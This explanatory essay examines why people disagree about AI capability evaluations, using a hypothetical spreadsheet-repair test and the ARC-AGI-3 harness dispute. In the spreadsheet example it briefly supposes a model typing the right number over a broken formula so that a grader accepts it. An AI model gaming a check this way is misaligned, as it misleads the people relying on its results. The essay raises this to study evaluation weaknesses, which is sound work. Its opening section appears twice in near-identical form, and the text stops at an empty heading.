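# Why disputes over AI capability evaluations persist: differing test criteria and purposes

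## What a capability evaluation shows, and three ways to disagree about it

An AI capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence system can do. Developers test each new model (the trained program at the core of an AI system) and publish the scores. Researchers use these scores to track progress, companies use them to choose products, and governments use them to help judge risks.

A capability evaluation is any test that people run to show what an AI system can do. The most familiar kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. Other kinds include expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe a system for dangerous or mistaken behaviour, and controlled trials, in which some people do a job with the system's help and others do it without. Usage varies, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro,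 Mester and colleagues, 2025) classes trials with people as impact evaluations instead.

Two people can accept the same score and still disagree about whether the model has the capability being tested. Part of the reason is that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities, as Kearns (2025) describes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. For example, they report a high score on mathematics problems as "mathematical reasoning". Inferring a capability from a score takes several steps, and a critic can object to any of them.

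### From a score to a claim

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether its model can repair faulty spreadsheets, so it collects 100 of them, each with a known error in a formula. Critics could already object to this collection, called the task set. The files might all come from one accounting textbook and look nothing like the files in a real office. The textbook, including its answers, might also have been in the model's training data. Evaluators call this contamination, meaning that test items or their answers appear in the training data. A contaminated score may reflect little more than memory.

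A language model on its own only turns text into more text. To open a file or recalculate a column, it needs a harness (also called a scaffold), the software around the model during a test. The harness sets the model's tools, its memory and how it manages its context, which is the text it has in front of it at any moment. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, treat the harness as a background condition, like the lighting in the room during an eye test, rather than as part of what the laboratory is testing. They concede that this is largely a convention, and that a sufficiently complex harness may amount to a new model.

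Another source of disagreement is elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. A low score may mean that the model is weak or that the testers put too little effort into elicitation.

Suppose the scoring program compares each repaired file with a reference copy. It may reject a correct repair made in a different way, and it may accept a file in which the model typed the right number over the broken formula instead of fixing it. Carro and colleagues warn evaluators not to confuse the quality they care about with the metric that stands in for it.

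An evaluation produces a score, say 60 out of 100. That score has a margin of error, which evaluators often don't report. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that only 16% of the language-model benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed in 2025 used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A benchmark can also reach saturation, meaning the best systems all score so high, for example 98, that it no longer separates them. Kearns notes that some researchers worry about running out of difficult tasks.

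The claim "this model can repair spreadsheets" goes beyond what happened in the test. It depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) uses a framework from Wallach and colleagues to identify where validity can fail. People start with a loose background concept ("good with spreadsheets"), narrow it to a systematised concept ("finds and corrects formula errors without changing anything else"), build an instrument, and take measurements with it. If they skip the narrowing, they have no definition to check the instrument against. Construct validity is also a problem in trials with people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that AI help can raise scores by making answers more fluent or wordy without improving the skill under study.

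Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, borrows a deeper version of the problem from the philosopher Nelson Goodman: any finite set of results fits several descriptions equally well. A model that answers a set of legal questions may have "general legal reasoning", or it may be good at "answering supplied-text legal questions". Both descriptions fit every item on the test. They differ in what they imply about whether the model can write a client memo that requires a search for current law, and more questions of the same sort won't show which description is right.

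The last step is from ability to behaviour in use, where the thing being judged is different. The laboratory tested a model; the accounts department will use a product built on that model, with a person checking its output, under a policy about which mistakes matter. Reynolds argues that evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the next. The laboratory may be right about its 100 files, and the department may show that its staff catch most errors in the product's drafts, but the laboratory's result may lend no support to the department's. He gives a real example from law, where vendors advertised research tools as free of hallucinations (confident false statements) because of how they had built them, but a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

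### What it takes to say that a model "can"

Even if everyone accepts the tasks, the harness and the scoring, they still have to settle what it means to say that a model "can" do something. Harding and Sharadin's answer, the most careful one, is roughly that a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it "tried". More precisely, there must be some set of background conditions under which, across a range of suitable tasks, the model's output reliably succeeds at X when aiming at X is the best explanation of that output.

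The two philosophers make no claim about a model's intentions when they say it tries; they include the condition to exclude lucky hits. If a model is told to output 57 whatever the question and is then asked for the sum of 23 and 34, it answers correctly without adding. Their test is to vary the question. A model that is adding should change its answer when 23 becomes 24, but not when the plus sign becomes the word "plus". Outputs that behave this way count as attempts, whether right or wrong. The evaluator discards the rest and measures how often the attempts succeed.

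This also allows for an old distinction in the study of language and mind between competence, an underlying ability, and performance, what a system does on a given occasion under given constraints. Someone who can tell Ming vases from forgeries may still get one wrong in bad light. Similarly, a model may fail with one prompt and succeed with another without any change in its competence. A model can also perform well without the competence a test is meant to measure. Harding and Sharadin cite work on BERT, an earlier language model, whose high scores on a test of logical inference came largely from three crude rules about sentence form, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance dropped on examples where those rules gave the wrong answer.

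The definition is a good one, I think most evaluators could live with it, and it still leaves plenty to fight over.

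## What a capability evaluation shows, and three ways to disagree about it

An AI capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence system can do. Developers test each new model (the trained program at the core of an AI system) and publish the scores. Researchers use these scores to track progress, companies use them to choose products, and governments use them to help judge risks.

A capability evaluation is any test of what an AI system can do. The most familiar kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems. Other kinds include expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe a system for dangerous or mistaken behaviour, and controlled trials, in which some people do a job with the system's help and others do it without. However, *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) classes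 trials with people as impact evaluations rather than capability evaluations.

Two people can accept the same benchmark score and still disagree about whether the model has the capability being tested. This is partly because AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities, as Kearns (2025) describes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. For example, they report a high score on mathematics problems as "mathematical reasoning". Inferring a capability from a score takes several steps, and a critic can object to any of them.

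### From a score to a claim

A hypothetical laboratory wants to know whether its model can repair faulty spreadsheets, so it collects a task set of 100 spreadsheets, each with a known error in a formula. A critic might object that the files all came from one accounting textbook and look nothing like those in a real office. Another might object that the model's training data included the textbook and its answers. Evaluators use the term "contamination" when a model's training data includes test items or their answers. A contaminated score may reflect little more than memory.

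A language model on its own only turns text into more text. To open a file or recalculate a column, it needs a harness (also called a scaffold), the software around the model during a test. The harness sets the model's tools, its memory and how it manages its context, which is the text available to the model at any moment. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin count the harness as a background condition rather than part of what is being tested, like the lighting in a room where an expert examines vases. They concede that this is largely a convention, and that a sufficiently complex harness may amount to a new model.

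People can also disagree about elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing power or further training. A low score may mean that the model is weak or that the testers did not try hard enough.

A scoring rule that compares each repaired file with a reference copy may reject a correct repair made in a different way. It may also accept a file in which the model simply typed the right number over the broken formula. Carro and colleagues warn evaluators not to confuse the quality they care about with the metric that stands in for it.

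The evaluation produces a score, say 60 out of 100. That score has a margin of error, which evaluators often don't report. Only 16% of the 445 language-model benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed in 2025 used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). A benchmark can also become saturated, meaning that the leading models all score so high, say 98, that it no longer separates them. Kearns notes that some researchers worry about running out of difficult tasks.

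The claim "this model can repair spreadsheets" goes beyond what happened in the test. It depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability that its makers say it measures. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) uses a framework from Wallach and colleagues to locate problems with validity. People start with a loose background concept ("good with spreadsheets"), narrow it to a systematised concept ("finds and corrects formula errors without changing anything else"), build an instrument, and take measurements with it. If they skip the narrowing, they have nothing to check the instrument against. Trials with people have the same problem. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that AI help can raise scores through fluent or wordy answers without improving the skill under study.

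Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, borrows a deeper version of the problem from the philosopher Nelson Goodman: any finite set of results fits several descriptions equally well. A model that answers a set of legal questions may have "general legal reasoning", or it may only be good at answering questions about a text it has been given. Both descriptions fit every item on the test, but they predict different results when a client wants a memo that requires a search for current law. Testing the model on more questions of the old sort won't show which description is right.

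The last step is from ability to behaviour in use, where the thing being evaluated changes. The laboratory tested a model, but the accounts department will use a product built on that model, with a person checking its output and a policy about which mistakes matter. Reynolds argues that evidence for one step doesn't automatically carry over to the next. Even if the laboratory is right about its 100 files, and the department separately shows that its staff catch most errors in the product's drafts, the first result may not support the second. He gives a real example from law, where vendors advertised research tools as free of hallucinations (confident false statements) because of how they had built them. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

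### What it takes to say that a model "can"

Even if everyone accepts the tasks, the harness and the scoring, they still have to decide what the word "can" requires. Harding and Sharadin propose, roughly, that a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it "tried". More precisely, there must be some set of background conditions under which, across a range of suitable tasks, the model's output reliably succeeds at X when aiming at X is the best explanation of that output.

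When the two philosophers say a model must try, they are making no claim about its intentions. They add this condition to exclude lucky hits. For example, a model told to output 57 whatever the question will give the correct sum of 23 and 34 without adding. To test for trying, they vary the question. A model that is adding should change its answer when 23 becomes 24, but not when the word "plus" replaces the plus sign. Outputs that behave this way count as attempts, right or wrong. The evaluator discards the rest and measures how often the attempts succeed.

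The study of language and mind has long distinguished competence, an underlying ability, from performance, which is what a system does on a given occasion under given constraints. Someone who can tell Ming vases from forgeries may still get one wrong in bad light, and a model may fail with one prompt and succeed with another while its competence stays the same. A model can also perform well without the competence being tested. Harding and Sharadin cite work on an earlier language model, BERT, whose high scores on tests of logical inference came largely from three crude rules about sentence form, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance dropped on examples where those rules gave the wrong answer.

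Most evaluators could probably accept this definition, but it leaves plenty to disagree about. It puts no number on "reliably." Its authors say the threshold depends on the capability, and that a single instance of hate speech may be worrying enough. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how training changes models' reasoning, formally counts a task as within a model's capability when the probability of success reaches a threshold δ. But δ can be any number above 0 and up to 1, so evaluators can still disagree about where to set it.

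The meaning of "tried" is also unsettled. There is no rule for how much a tester must reword a question to be sure the model isn't relying on something it memorised. Refusals are a harder problem. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and Harding and Sharadin think this mostly leaves the ability in place and makes attempts rarer. But they admit that if the training worked so well that no prompt ever produced an attempt, people would want to say the ability was gone, and their definition may imply that it wasn't.

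The phrase "some set of background conditions" also makes a capability easier to prove than to rule out. One good harness is enough to show that a model can do something, but failures with any number of bad ones don't quite show that it can't, because someone who believes it can may always ask for another round of elicitation.

### One model, three figures

In the spreadsheet example, the laboratory now runs the model ten times on each of the 100 files. The model solves 60 files on a single attempt, 85 at least once in ten attempts, and 40 on all ten. So it fails every attempt on 15 files and succeeds on only some attempts on the remaining 45. If the single attempt was typical, the model solves those 45 about 44% of the time (20/45).

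The 60% figure alone would not have shown this. If the chance of success had been 60% on every file, ten independent attempts would have produced at least one success on about 99.99% of files (1 − 0.4¹⁰) and ten successes on about 0.6% (0.6¹⁰).

A researcher who ranks models will want the 60 percent score. It supports the modest claim that one attempt at another file of the same kind, under the same harness, should succeed about six times in ten, give or take ten percentage points because the sample is small. The score is easy to collect and compare, though a rival model's 64 percent would be very weak evidence that the rival is better.

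The figure of 85 supports the claim that the model can usually produce a correct repair within ten attempts. That is useful to someone who can easily check the repairs, for example against a known total. It also matters to a safety team if the task is harmful and an attacker needs only one success. But a user who can't check the ten files has no way to tell which is correct. Allowing ten attempts also raises the score that guessing can achieve: on a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing would get about 94 out of 100 questions right.

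The accounts department wants to leave the software running overnight, so it will look at the 40 files on which the software succeeded ten times out of ten. At the usual 95% confidence, ten successes out of ten on a file are still compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%. Showing a rate of 99% on one file takes about 300 successes in a row. The department also doesn't know in advance whether tomorrow's file will resemble the 40 or the other 60.

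### Facts, criteria and purposes

Two people who disagree about whether this model "can repair spreadsheets" might be disagreeing about facts. Suppose 20 of the files had circulated on a public forum, along with their repairs, before the laboratory trained the model. One person thinks the model repaired those files from memory, and the other doesn't. The laboratory could settle this by searching its training data, or by planting the same faults in fresh files and checking whether the success rate holds. Outsiders usually can't see the training data and have to rely on fresh files, which makes the dispute harder to settle, but it is still about facts.

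They might instead agree that the run was clean but disagree over the criterion, the standard a result must meet to support a claim about capability. One might accept a single success in ten attempts while the other requires ten. More spreadsheets won't settle this disagreement. Criteria can differ in much more than the required success rate. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, describes a stalemate between people who think success on apparently cognitive tasks shows that a model has cognitive capacities and people who think no amount of success could show this, because of how the model achieves it. Some in the first camp accuse the second of anthropocentric bias, of accepting only the human way of doing a task. To resolve the stalemate, Yetman looks for a factual question that both camps should care about, namely whether these models work by means of internal representations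 or by memorisation and a kind of table look-up.

Or they might differ over the evaluation's purpose, meaning the decision or question its result is meant to serve. The researcher wants to know which of two models is better, while the head of accounts wants to know whether either is good enough. The researcher can rank two models that are both too poor to use, and the head of accounts may not need a ranking if both are good enough. Teachers make a similar distinction between formative evaluation, which guides further work, and summative evaluation, which judges the result. Reynolds adopts a view from educational testing that validity is a property of a particular interpretation and use of the scores, never of the test alone. On that view, whether a benchmark is good depends on how its scores are interpreted and used.

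An evaluation's purpose often determines its criteria, which is why people confuse the two. But people with the same purpose can still choose different criteria. Two accountants who face the same decision, with the same files and the same budget for errors, may set different passing standards because one of them minds a wrong invoice more.

### Taking the word away

People rarely say which of these disagreements they are having, but a test from philosophy helps identify it. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), starts with a puzzle from William James in which a man circles a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the trunk between them. People dispute whether the man goes round the squirrel, but they agree on who moved where and disagree only about what "go round" means.

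Chalmers's remedy, the method of elimination, is to ban the contested word. The parties then look for a part of the original argument that they can state without the word and still disagree about. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly about the facts; otherwise it was very likely about the word. When the argument is over what something is, he suggests using subscripts to separate the word's meanings. For example, "can₁" could mean "succeeds at least once in ten attempts" and "can₂" could mean "succeeds every time". Both parties agree that the model can₁ repair 85 files and can₂ repair 40, so they no longer disagree about its record. If one of them still objects that the model memorised 20 of them, there is a factual dispute that doesn't depend on the meaning of "can".

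That separates factual disagreements from verbal ones. Asking what each person wants to decide then separates disagreements about the criterion from differences in purpose. If the dispute disappears once one person says they are deciding which model to study next and the other says they are deciding whether to let the model work on the ledgers, they had different purposes. If both have the same decision in mind and still want different figures, they disagree about the criterion. Chalmers similarly recommends asking what role people want a thing to play instead of what it really is.

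The test has limits. Its result applies to a particular pair of people, since the same sentence can start a verbal dispute between one pair and a factual dispute between another. Many disputes are partly verbal and partly factual. A word may also be so basic that people can't state their disagreement without it, though Chalmers thinks this is rare.

He notes at the outset that sometimes a great deal depends on the word, and this is the limit that matters most for AI. Someone has to decide what the words in a law or contract cover. Suppose the department's contract says that payment falls due once the software "is able to repair the department's standard files". Because the result is 85 on one reading and 40 on another, the parties may agree on every fact about the model and still end up in court. *Disagreements*, an introduction to the philosophical debate, describes some disputes about words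 as negotiations over which standard to adopt, and an argument like this can be one of them. The parties could have written the number of attempts and the required success rate into the contract, but they would then have had the same argument while drafting it.

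## ARC-AGI-3: whether the model or the whole system is being tested

In the spreadsheet example, everyone accepted the harness the laboratory had chosen. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, shows how much a score can depend on the harness. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with one OpenAI set up. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that makes the games, didn't challenge the higher score. The argument was over whether an official score should describe a model alone or a model together with the software its developer provides.

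### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small computer games described in the launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press one of five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. Nobody tells the player what the objects are, what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels. The first is so easy that random play sometimes gets through it, and later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and cultural symbols and tried not to copy existing games, so that players would have to work things out rather than recall them.

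Anyone can play 25 of the games. Another 55 are "semi-private", and the foundation uses them to test commercial models over the internet and calculate their official scores. It keeps a further 55 fully private for a prize competition.

The scoring rule rewards completing levels in few actions. For each level a model completes, the foundation takes a human baseline (the number of actions a fairly typical successful player needed), divides it by the number the model took and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets 25% and a model that takes 100 gets 1%. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, and an unfinished level earns nothing. Later levels carry more weight, so in a game with five levels, a model that matches the baseline on the first four and never finishes the last scores 67%. The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

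Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can reason at length, or run a program that searches for a solution, without lowering its score. So a harness that helps the model remember or calculate can raise the score without reducing measured efficiency.

The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered it for inclusion only if at least two of them finished it, but OpenAI estimated from the official gameplay logs that the average tester would score 48%. The foundation has also changed its human baseline. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported in March that the foundation was using the second-best of the ten players. By April it had switched to the upper median of those who completed the level, and the listed score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had risen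 from 0.25% to 0.50%.

### What the first harness left out

The launch paper said official scores would be measured without a harness. Testing still requires software to pass the grids to the model and its moves back to the game, and that software is itself a minimal harness. It gave the model no tools. A short prompt told the model that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win, and that "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn."

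Current models usually reason in private before they write a reply. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded this reasoning after every action, so Sol could still see its past moves and brief notes but not the thinking behind them. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the model could see at most about 42 screens, while the sixth level of one public game takes about 50 actions.

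ARC Prize tested models without engineered harnesses because it wanted to measure the model's general intelligence rather than the human ingenuity that goes into a harness, and because its human testers had played without briefing or tools. It also had some evidence from before the launch, when it hired researchers to build general harnesses around three of the public games, then tried those harnesses on the whole public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of a game called TR87 but stayed at 0.0% on another game, BP35. ARC Prize concluded that performance with engineered harnesses doesn't carry over to unseen games.

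Those two results don't quite show that. Neither TR87 nor BP35 is among the three games that the paper names as the researchers' targets. On the paper's own account, then, the harness seems to have carried over to one unfamiliar game and failed on another, and the zero on BP35 may only mean that Opus 4.6 couldn't play that game with any amount of help. The evidence is better for a weaker claim, that success on games the builders have studied is a poor guide to the rest. (The foundation made a related point about the public games by releasing a harness that scores 100% on all of them. It replays human moves.)

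ARC Prize at first treated low scores as evidence about the models. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays and reasoning traces from two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. It describes models noticing what a key did without understanding what it was for, mistaking a new game for Tetris or Breakout, and clearing a level without learning anything they could use on the next. Staff checked these observations by hand, but a model that can't see its earlier reasoning will struggle to carry a lesson forward however clever it is, so the replays alone couldn't show how much of the failure was due to the model.

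### OpenAI's experiment

Sol's official score was 7.8%. This puzzled OpenAI because the same model had finished Pokémon FireRed and solved open problems in mathematics. On 29 July 2026, the company published the results of running Sol on the 25 public games with two settings changed. The first, retained reasoning, keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation from one move to the next. The second, compaction, summarizes old material when the conversation grows too long, whereas the official harness cut that material. With both settings on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

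This is good evidence that the official harness had held Sol back, since the model and the games were the same and neither setting gives hints about how to play. However, OpenAI was testing its own product, and the gain is for both settings combined. OpenAI also measured the length limit in tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes) instead of characters, a change it considers minor because nearly all the text is grids.

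Press coverage soon overstated the result. Five days earlier, Anthropic's new model had set the official record of 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared that score with OpenAI's 38.3%. But Sol earned its score on the public games and Opus 5 on the semi-private ones, and the two sets aren't equally hard. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games, while its official semi-private score was 7.8%. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports 4.9% and 1.5% for an earlier Claude model. Both pairs are consistent with ARC Prize's launch paper, which describes the public games as easier, although ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* now describes them as harder. The claim that Sol beat Opus 5 will have little support until someone runs both models on the same games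 with comparable settings.

### Chollet's line, and who falls on which side

ARC Prize replied that its official scores left out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. The Decoder reported that François Chollet, who co-founded the organisation and designed the benchmark, then accepted general-purpose settings in a developer's API (the interface through which programs send requests to a model). His conditions were that the developer hadn't made them for ARC-AGI-3 and that every API user could turn them on. He still ruled out harnesses that people build to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but thought this tolerable if testers report settings and costs clearly.

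OpenAI's two settings pass this test fairly easily. The company uses both in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool, and tells outside developers to use them too.

Other systems are harder to classify. Symbolica built a harness called Arcgentica, in which one copy of a model delegates play to other copies and reads their summaries. On Hacker News, in *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, the commenter lairv relayed the builders' claim that the harness wasn't specific to the benchmark. Chollet replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told readers to look at the prompts.

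Both descriptions seem to fit AVO, an agent that the chip maker NVIDIA built for long engineering jobs, such as tuning the low-level code that runs on its processors. AVO has a memory that outlasts any single conversation and a supervisor that redirects the main agent when it gets stuck. With Claude Opus 5 as the model, AVO finished all 183 levels of the public games and scored 100. NVIDIA says it carried the agent over unchanged from its engineering work, which would make AVO the kind of system Chollet permits. But its engineers wrote a new interface for the games and borrowed design principles from *VISTA* (2026), a harness whose makers evaluated it on the same 25 public games. That part looks like the kind of help Chollet wanted to exclude.

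NVIDIA warns against treating the gap between Opus 5's official 30% and AVO's 100% as AVO's contribution, because the reasoning setting and much else differed. The games differed too. Still, VISTA with Opus 5 also completed all 183 levels, taking 7,542 actions to AVO's 6,624. Since two quite different systems cleared every level with the same model, it's hard to believe that the official harness brought out everything the model could do.

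### Astra's twelve scores

OpenAI launched its next model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026. The same day, ARC Prize published the model's scores from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it carries forward in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter harness uses context features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, these are compaction and a reasoning state that the system preserves between requests in a form ARC Prize can't read. The scores below, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, are for the semi-private games. The reasoning effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it replies.

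| Effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Difference in points | Standard cost (rounded) | Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
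| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The runs with the adapter scored higher and cost less at every setting. On the public and semi-private games that Astra solved both with and without the adapter, it used 49% fewer tokens with it.

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the model's widely repeated score of 99.9% beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5. A footnote explains that Astra ran with two settings changed, and a reader who missed it would have credited the new model with a 92-point gain over Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which admits that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison, gives the like-for-like scores with the Standard harness as 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, a gain of 55 points. The remaining 37 points appear only when Astra uses the adapter, and OpenAI's table has no adapter score for Sol. OpenAI's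 July figure of 38.3% gives a rough idea of what Sol might have scored with the adapter, though it comes from different games.

The comparison with Opus 5 also needs adjusting for effort level. OpenAI's table gives each model's best score at any effort, but ARC Prize had tested Opus 5 only at high effort because time was short. At high effort on the Standard harness, Astra scored 54.8% and Opus 5 scored 30.2%. These scores are comparable only if "high" means much the same thing at both companies.

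One row in the Standard column looks wrong. Astra scored 35.2% with effort set to none and 17.5% with it set to low, though every increase in effort from low upwards improved the score. Chance alone seems unlikely to explain the 17.7-point gap, even though ARC Prize bases each score on a single run. Scores on a game lie between 0 and 100, so if chance affects each of the 55 games separately, the difference between two averages like these has a standard error of at most about eight points. A fault in one of the runs could also explain the gap, since the testing policy mentions timeouts and failed retries.

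Or the effect may be real but have little to do with reasoning being harmful. The Standard harness discards private reasoning and keeps what the model writes openly. With private reasoning turned off, the model might write more of its reasoning openly, so the harness would keep more of it. This is a guess, but someone could check it by repeating both runs a few times and comparing the length of the notes. The adapter score at "none" is also puzzling. If the model did no private reasoning, the adapter had little of it to preserve, yet the score was 61.5 points higher than on the Standard harness. Perhaps most of the gain came from the better record of past moves.

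### Whether outsiders can use the adapter

Press accounts conflict on how accessible the adapter is to other developers. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* described it as proprietary and "inaccessible to rival developers". TNW wrote that the adapter relies on documented features that any developer can call.

The primary documents support TNW. In July, OpenAI told developers how to turn on both settings in its newer Responses API. They pass along the previous response's identifier, which retains the reasoning automatically, and enable compaction. ARC Prize says its open-source testing repository documents both harnesses, and its documentation shows how to download the code and run it with a key from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI. The adapter is not limited to OpenAI's models. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), a later paper on a rival system,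 lists Provider Adapter entries for both Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

The word "proprietary" is partly justified, because outsiders can switch the features on but can't read the reasoning state that OpenAI preserves. They also can't reproduce the 99.9% result, because they don't have access to the semi-private games. But they can run the 25 public games and see whether the two harnesses differ by a similar amount.

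### Equal conditions or real ones

ARC Prize argues for the Standard harness on the grounds that researchers comparing models should hold everything else constant. If each company manages memory in its own way, a difference between two scores may come from the memory management rather than the model. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It believes a future AGI should be able to solve each game with the Standard harness, which supplies all the information a player needs.

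Testing models with identical software can still favor some over others. OpenAI trains its models to reason privately and to rely on having that reasoning available on the next turn. Another company might train its models to write more of their plans into their replies. Discarding private reasoning would then hurt OpenAI's models far more, and the ranking would partly reflect where each model records its reasoning. OpenAI's experiment shows that discarding it hurt Sol's performance substantially, but doesn't show how much it affected Claude's. The Decoder described a further dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older type of API that lacked features Anthropic's already offered. If so, the test conditions weren't even nominally equal.

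The benchmark could never quite test the model alone, because someone has to choose the interface. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) lists the choices the benchmark leaves to the builder, including whether the model gets pictures, grids of symbols or summaries of objects, and whether it can run code. The launch paper also concedes that a model may be using tools behind its API where testers can't see them. The foundation expected the best ideas from harnesses to end up behind the API too, just as step-by-step reasoning began as a prompting technique and later became part of the models.

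The comparison with people doesn't favour the Standard harness either. ARC Prize says in its testing policy that it tries to use exactly the same procedure for humans and machines. The human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so on this point the adapter is closer to the human procedure than the Standard harness is. The testers had no scratch pad and couldn't run code, which ARC Prize sensibly cites when it sets apart Astra's results with PRO-LONG, a harness in which Astra wrote its own maze solvers and route planners.

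OpenAI defends its settings by arguing that they match real use. Developers will run the model they choose with memory switched on, so a score without memory is of little use to them. This argument is sound but limited, because people use models in different harnesses. People who use Codex, for example, let the model run code, which ARC Prize's harnesses don't.

 

Strands Agents, which makes an agent toolkit, claims a near-perfect score in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, using the same harness that developers ship to customers. The setups used in practice also change quickly. OpenAI announced on Astra's launch page that Codex would soon stop relying on compaction for Astra by default and instead let the model keep notes and search its earlier conversation.

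The right harness therefore depends on the reader's purpose. Customers who buy access to Astra get the context features along with the model, so they have no reason to exclude those features from the test. But a researcher studying whether models are getting better at learning new games needs to use the same harness for every model.

### What the second score settled

ARC Prize said in September that it would report both results from then on, and the notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now distinguish the two harnesses. As a result, nobody has to argue about whether Astra "really" scored 62.7% or 99.9%, and if someone compares 99.9% with 7.8%, others can point out the mistake.

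ARC Prize's commitment to report results under two conditions is weaker than it first sounded. By late November, its testing policy stated only that ARC Prize "may" do so. The policy also caps spending at $10,000 a run, but all twelve of Astra's runs cost more than that. If ARC Prize held earlier models to the cap, it tested them under a stricter spending limit than it applied to Astra.

The second score didn't settle what a near-perfect result means. At a news conference on launch day, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people might look back on this as the time when AGI arrived, and added, "I think it might be about this model." ARC Prize wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", although Astra with the adapter had used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and the organisation's president, Greg Kamradt, called it the best model they had ever tested. ARC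 Prize had said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system was AGI, and it noted that the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of the world.

Running the games again wouldn't settle the dispute, since both sides accept the scores. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) points out that the scoring rule compares behaviour and leaves the underlying ability to adapt unresolved, so even a model that plays as efficiently as a person may not learn as a person does. ARC Prize's refusal seems right on its own definition, which covers any skill a human can acquire. Brockman was making a looser judgement about how people will date the arrival of AGI, and no score on 55 games could confirm or refute it.

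The dispute began over whether the harness was limiting Sol's performance, a factual question that OpenAI's experiment largely answered. The two sides still want scores for different purposes, either to compare models or to predict how they perform in products, but two labelled scores let each side use the one it needs. They also still disagree about the criterion for AGI.

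## METR's time horizon: how often a model must succeed, and what counts as success

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is how long a skilled person would take. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the harness, but a time horizon depends more on two choices METR makes about the results: how often a model must succeed, and which runs count as successes. Requiring a higher success rate can cut the same model's time horizon from nearly five hours to under half an hour. For GPT-5.6 Sol, different ways of counting successes produced time horizons from 11 hours to more than 270.

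### From timed people to a curve

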